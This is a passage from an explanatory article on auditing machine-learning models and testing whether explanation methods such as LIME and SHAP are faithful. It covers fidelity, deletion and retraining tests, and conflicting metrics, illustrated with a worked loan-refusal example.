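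These savings depend on the auditor knowing what kind of model they are auditing, as the results on informative explanations suggest, and on the provider being honest. If a provider returns true labels but may lie about its anchors, the auditor needs up to about 18,000 queries to check an anchor's stated precision to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. The 300 random pairs take only 600 queries. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the anchors when a provider is likely to lie.

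If the provider takes both the labels and the explanations from a different model, an auditor who sees only these can't detect the substitution. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also conclude that an auditor needs more access than the people who receive the explanations have. They expect companies to resist publishing valuable models in full, but a company could give an auditor access without publishing anything.

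*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies the trade-offs between seeing a model's inner layers, making more queries, and using a larger model to do the auditing. One of its tasks is to detect when a developer has answered a query with the model's response to a different input.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which the model's owner does most of the evaluations behind a statistical claim and the auditor checks far fewer. A surrogate's fidelity to a classifier could be such a claim, since each evaluation only involves checking whether their labels match.

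An auditor with full access also has to confirm that the model it received is the one that makes the decisions. It can check this by running randomly chosen past applications from the pooled records through the submitted model and comparing the results with the recorded decisions. If the company's real model would decide differently for at least 5% of applicants, a sample of about 60 would reveal a mismatch with 95% probability.

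## Testing whether an explanation is accurate

A surrogate that closely matches a model's outputs can still identify the wrong features. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares LIME explanations under different treatments of numerical columns, such as cutting them into ranges. The features' weights changed, but R² stayed almost constant, so R² alone would not have revealed the change. Other tests check the listed features more directly, but their results often conflict.

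### Models whose features are known

One can test an explanation method by applying it to a model that people can read and comparing the explanations with the model itself. "Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, reports such a test on logistic regressions and decision trees trained on book and DVD reviews. The models were limited to ten words per review, and LIME's ten-word lists included over 90% of the words the models used. A simpler method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

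The 90% figure doesn't account for extra words or wrong weights. If a decision tree used four words to classify a review, a ten-word explanation could include all four and six others that had no effect.

These models were also easy cases, because an explanation limited to ten words can still include every word that a ten-word model uses. A neural network may use hundreds of words in combination. LIME can do worse even on simple models. Gaudel and colleagues found that it recovered only 52% of a logistic regression's features.

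If a black box is itself a linear model, a linear surrogate should be able to reproduce it. Han and colleagues call this model recovery and treat it as a minimum requirement, so failing the test is more informative than passing it. LIME's default method for tabular data fails this test because it groups feature values into bins, which causes errors on linear models even with unlimited perturbations.

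The result also depends on what counts as the right answer. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations of logistic regressions with the models' coefficients. On a set of home loan data, the top features in the explanation matched those with the largest coefficients 100% of the time for gradients, 91% for LIME, 20% for SHAP and 15% for random weights. Gradients were bound to score highest, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its list of coefficients multiplied by a single number. SHAP roughly multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so a feature with a large coefficient gets a SHAP value near zero if the applicant is average in that respect. SHAP's low score shows that it measures something other than the coefficients, and isn't evidence that it does so badly.

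Other researchers generate data in which only certain features determine the outcome, and check whether explanations list those features. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate without using those features. If the outcome depends on A and B, which are correlated with C and D, the model may use C and D instead. The test would then mark a correct explanation as wrong.

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) tested LIME on a random forest trained on three informative features and seven redundant ones. When the data had little noise, LIME's top three features matched the forest's own ranking much better than they matched the three informative features. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this mismatch by generating data with independent features, but features in real data are rarely independent.

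The known answer can also come from the trained model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on a set of artificial pictures of birds made up of parts such as a beak and wings. A part's importance is the drop in the model's score when that part is missing. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so removing a part produces a picture similar to those the model was trained on. The paper extends this method to silhouettes, time series and tables, and finds significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

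Even this answer involves a choice. If two parts are each enough to identify a bird, both get an importance of zero, as do two passages that each contain the full answer to a question.

### Removing the listed features

For a black box with no known answer, one can remove the features that an explanation lists and see what happens. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, bring the main tests of this kind into one notation. Let f be the model's score for the class it predicted, x the explained input, and R the set of listed features. Then

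sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the listed features alone keep the model's score high. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's score falls when those features are removed.

A deletion curve uses the whole ranking. One removes the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to the top L, and averages the drops:

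average drop = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top k features)], for k from 0 to L

Infidelity uses the weights themselves. If φ is the list of weights and I is a random change subtracted from the input, then

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

This measure is the squared error in predicting how much the output changes when the input is perturbed. For an anchored linear surrogate, it equals the mean squared error on the same perturbations, so it gives no information beyond a fidelity score.

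Deletion curves can give strange results when features interact. Take the four-feature model used earlier, f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d + 3ab + bc, at the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Removing a, b, c or d alone, by setting it to −1, lowers the output by 14, 14, 6 or 2 respectively. The ranking a, b, c, d is consistent with these effects and has an average drop of 13.6. But the ranking a, c, d, b scores 15.2, the highest possible, although it puts b last. Once a is removed, the interaction between a and b cancels most of b's own effect, so removing b changes the output little.

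All these tests also require a replacement for each removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods by deletion curves depends heavily on which replacement is used. For example, if the software replaces removed pixels with black, removing a black dog hardly changes the picture, so the dog will seem unimportant. Replacing features may also create inputs that could never occur.

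OpenXAI includes a test that adds noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the predicted probability moves. On a logistic regression model trained on census data, LIME scored 0.126 and gradients scored 0.124, where higher is better. But gradients ranked the model's coefficients almost perfectly, while LIME's top features matched the model's 92% of the time. The difference in scores is tiny, but a test that can rank an approximation above the exact answer shouldn't be used to choose between two methods with similar scores.

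### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. It replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every image of a data set with an uninformative value. It then trains a new model on the altered images, repeating the training five times to average out chance. If the new models are much less accurate, the replaced pixels contained information that the models couldn't get from the remaining ones.

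As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR indicates which features matter in the data set more than which ones a particular model uses. For example, if one deleted "Posting" from every message and retrained the newsgroup classifier that relied on it, the new classifier could probably use "Host" and other header words and remain about as accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to an explanation that correctly listed "Posting". The 2018 ROAR paper acknowledges that when several variables are completely redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed.

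The new model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If the missing pixels trace the outline of a bird, for instance, the model may recognise the outline. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry an explanation is. ROAR tests a method over a whole data set, so it can't show whether one applicant's explanation is correct.

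### Randomising the model or the explanation

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model loses that learning. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time, and explaining the same input again. Some popular methods for explaining image models produced nearly the same picture as before, so the picture can't have depended much on the network's training.

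LIME is unlikely to fail this way because it fits whatever outputs the model returns. But passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy, since a list of the wrong features can change as much as a correct list. The display can also mislead. A random network may barely respond to any part of an image, but if the software shows the largest weight in full colour regardless of its size, a weak effect will still look strong.

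Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damage the explanation instead of the model. They turn a method's explanations into a predictor. For each feature, they plot its contribution against its value across many explained cases and average the points into a curve. They then add up the curves to predict the black box's output for a new case. On 13 data sets with four kinds of model, these predictions had an average R² of 0.80 for SHAP and 0.54 for LIME. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, R² fell to −0.42 for SHAP and −0.22 for LIME, so the score depends on what the explanations contain.

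This tests many explanations at once. A LIME explanation could be accurate for its own case, but averaging it with others could hide that accuracy.

Selbæk and Hammer also used damaged explanations to test six measures of explanation quality. The infidelity measure failed to detect shuffled explanations properly. Damaged explanations scored better than intact ones on measures of complexity and sparseness. A developer who selects explanations for brevity alone could therefore choose worse ones.

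### Asking people to predict the model

If an explanation is accurate and people understand it, they should be able to predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation, and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, and predict the output for an altered input.

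People can often guess a model's output without an explanation, so a test has to measure how well they guess both with and without one, as Hase and Bansal's did. Their mixed results for LIME suggest that a method that helps people guess on one kind of data may not help on another.

This test, like a fidelity score, can't show which of two features the model uses if they always have the same value. An accurate list of 40 features could also fail the test because nobody can use it.

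Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers replace the participants with language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model can bypass the explanation, for example by working out the answer from the input alone, in which case its success reveals nothing about the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer raise a similar objection to training a "student" model on explanations and measuring how much it improves. A stronger student can get more out of the same explanation, so changing the student can change which of two explanations scores higher.

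### When two tests give opposite answers

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan if (a and b) or (c and d), where

- a is a short credit history,
- b is high card debt,
- c is a missed payment, and
- d is a large number of recent loan applications.

All four are true of one applicant. The model's score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and the explanation can list only two features.

| Listed features | Score with only these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
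|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each list gets the best possible score on one test and the worst possible score on the other. A short credit history and high card debt are enough for a refusal, but fixing both would not get the applicant the loan, because c and d would remain. Fixing the short credit history and the missed payment would get the loan, but those two problems alone would not have led to a refusal.

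Which list is more accurate depends on the question. An auditor asking what is enough for a refusal needs a and b, while the applicant, who wants to know what to change, needs a and c. R² doesn't help to choose between them. If all combinations are equally likely, each feature accounts for a seventh of the variation in the score, so any two features give an R² of 0.29. Which two features LIME selects would then depend on sampling noise.

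If one removes a single feature at a time, infidelity gives the best score to an explanation that assigns all four features a weight of zero, because no single removal changes the refusal.

The two-feature limit causes much of the trouble. The list a, b, c passes both tests, because the three problems together are enough for a refusal and fixing all of them gets the loan approved.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts can arise even when a model has no all-or-nothing rules. They construct a score that depends on four features and never falls when a feature is added, then compare three explanations of it. One is best by infidelity, another by sufficiency, and the third by comprehensiveness.

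Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to mean. "Because of a and b" could mean that a and b were enough, or that the decision would have been different without them. An evaluator has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score counts as support for the explanation, and how to combine the comparisons. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in these terms and propose that whoever runs a test should justify these choices by the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it, and its purpose.

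Shanklin and colleagues try this on a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing the reasons in a notice of refusal. The procedure uses a version of SHAP to work out how much each feature contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, since the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this, but their own example uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each feature.

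Accuracy is harder to judge when features interact. Suppose a short credit history and high card debt together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving the credit history and the card debt 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card debt would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed problem. If the card debt was recorded by mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

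Ranking each factor instead by what correcting it alone would achieve fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one then achieves nothing, so the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule. Their proposal requires people to state and defend their choices, but two careful people could still defend different ones. In the example, a notice with four reasons would avoid the problem and still follow the official US advice not to give more than four.

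### What benchmark suites have found

Software packages can now compute many of these measures at once. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) counts over 30 in Quantus, one of the most comprehensive packages. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 measures in the literature.

Different measures of faithfulness often give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. The paper recommends using several measures and reporting where their results differ.

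*DocXEval* (2026) compared measures on models that read documents containing both text and images. One measure of faithfulness correlated moderately with others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, but infidelity and a measure of monotonicity did not correlate with any of the rest. These two also did not reliably distinguish between explanation methods.

A method can also do well on one property and badly on another. In OpenXAI, LIME was among the best methods at identifying features that move the prediction. But when the researchers changed the inputs slightly, LIME's weights changed by amounts in the same broad range as random weights did. Sampling noise probably caused part of this change.

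A low correlation between two measures doesn't show that either is faulty. In the loan example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the two lists in opposite orders, and each ranking is correct for the property it measures. Averaging the two measures would give both lists the same middling score and hide the difference that matters to the applicant. Selbæk and Hammer's results are a better reason to reject a measure, because a measure of accuracy should at least give a deliberately scrambled explanation a lower score.

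### When explanation methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all thought the weights could not be compared across methods.

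Krishna and colleagues measured agreement among six explanation methods. On the COMPAS data, which have only seven features, they compared the top five features from each method. Two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average, so high overlap there is weak evidence that the methods agree. On news articles, they compared the top 11 words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the words appeared in the same position on both lists. Disagreement seemed to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

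On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP that queries the model agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But both hide the same patches of the image, so they can make the same mistakes. For example, neither would reveal that a model responds to sepia tones. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

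Agreement between explanation methods is still useful evidence. *XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP gave similar patterns for several features in German credit data, including loan duration and size. It treats this as a sign that the patterns don't come from a single technique, but not as proof that they are correct.

Disagreement between explanation methods is hard to interpret because methods such as gradients and SHAP measure different things. If two methods use the same perturbations and replacement values but list different features, the cause may be sampling noise, interactions between features, or near-ties in their importance scores. If the perturbations or replacement values differ, both methods may be right.

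### Checking a single explanation

Someone with access to the model can check one sparse explanation as follows:

1. State the question the explanation should answer, such as "What would this applicant have to change to get the loan?"
2. State the neighbourhood, in units the reader understands, and the maximum number of terms, K.
3. Measure the error on fresh perturbations from that neighbourhood, and separately at the explained input. Han and colleagues know of no LIME implementation that sets perturbations aside for this, so one usually has to generate them.
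4. Repeat the run with new random perturbations. As *ABLE* puts it, changing the sampling seed should not result in a significantly different explanation.
5. Add terms until the answer to the question stops changing.
6. Make the change that the answer suggests and query the model.

Testing by repetition takes many runs. If ten runs all give the same answer, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about a quarter of runs would give a different one. With sixty identical runs, that limit falls to about 5%.

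For the loan model, with all combinations equally likely and each feature coded as 1 if present and 0 if not, the best surrogates are:

| Terms | R² | Output for the applicant (model: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any two features | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Any three features | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| ab, cd | 0.86 | 1.56 |
| ab, cd, abcd | 1 | 1 |

Repeated runs select different features when the explanation has two or three terms, but the same features with about the same weights when it has four. The four-term explanation is stable but incomplete, since its R² of 0.57 leaves 43% of the variance unexplained. No single features are left to add, so the next step is to try products of features.

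Adding the two products ab and cd raises R² to 0.86, but the surrogate's output for the applicant is further off than that of any other surrogate. The average error alone would not reveal this. Adding abcd makes the surrogate exact. It then shows that the applicant has two separate grounds for refusal, each requiring two problems, and has to fix one problem from each. Querying the model with a corrected credit history and no missed payment confirms this.

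If a model has hundreds of features, the list in the explanation may keep changing as it grows, even after it is too long to read. But if the top two features and their directions stay the same from K = 5 to K = 20 features and across repeated runs, a developer can report those two and say that the rest of the list is uncertain. If no features stay the same at a readable length, the developer shouldn't present a short list as the reason for the decision.
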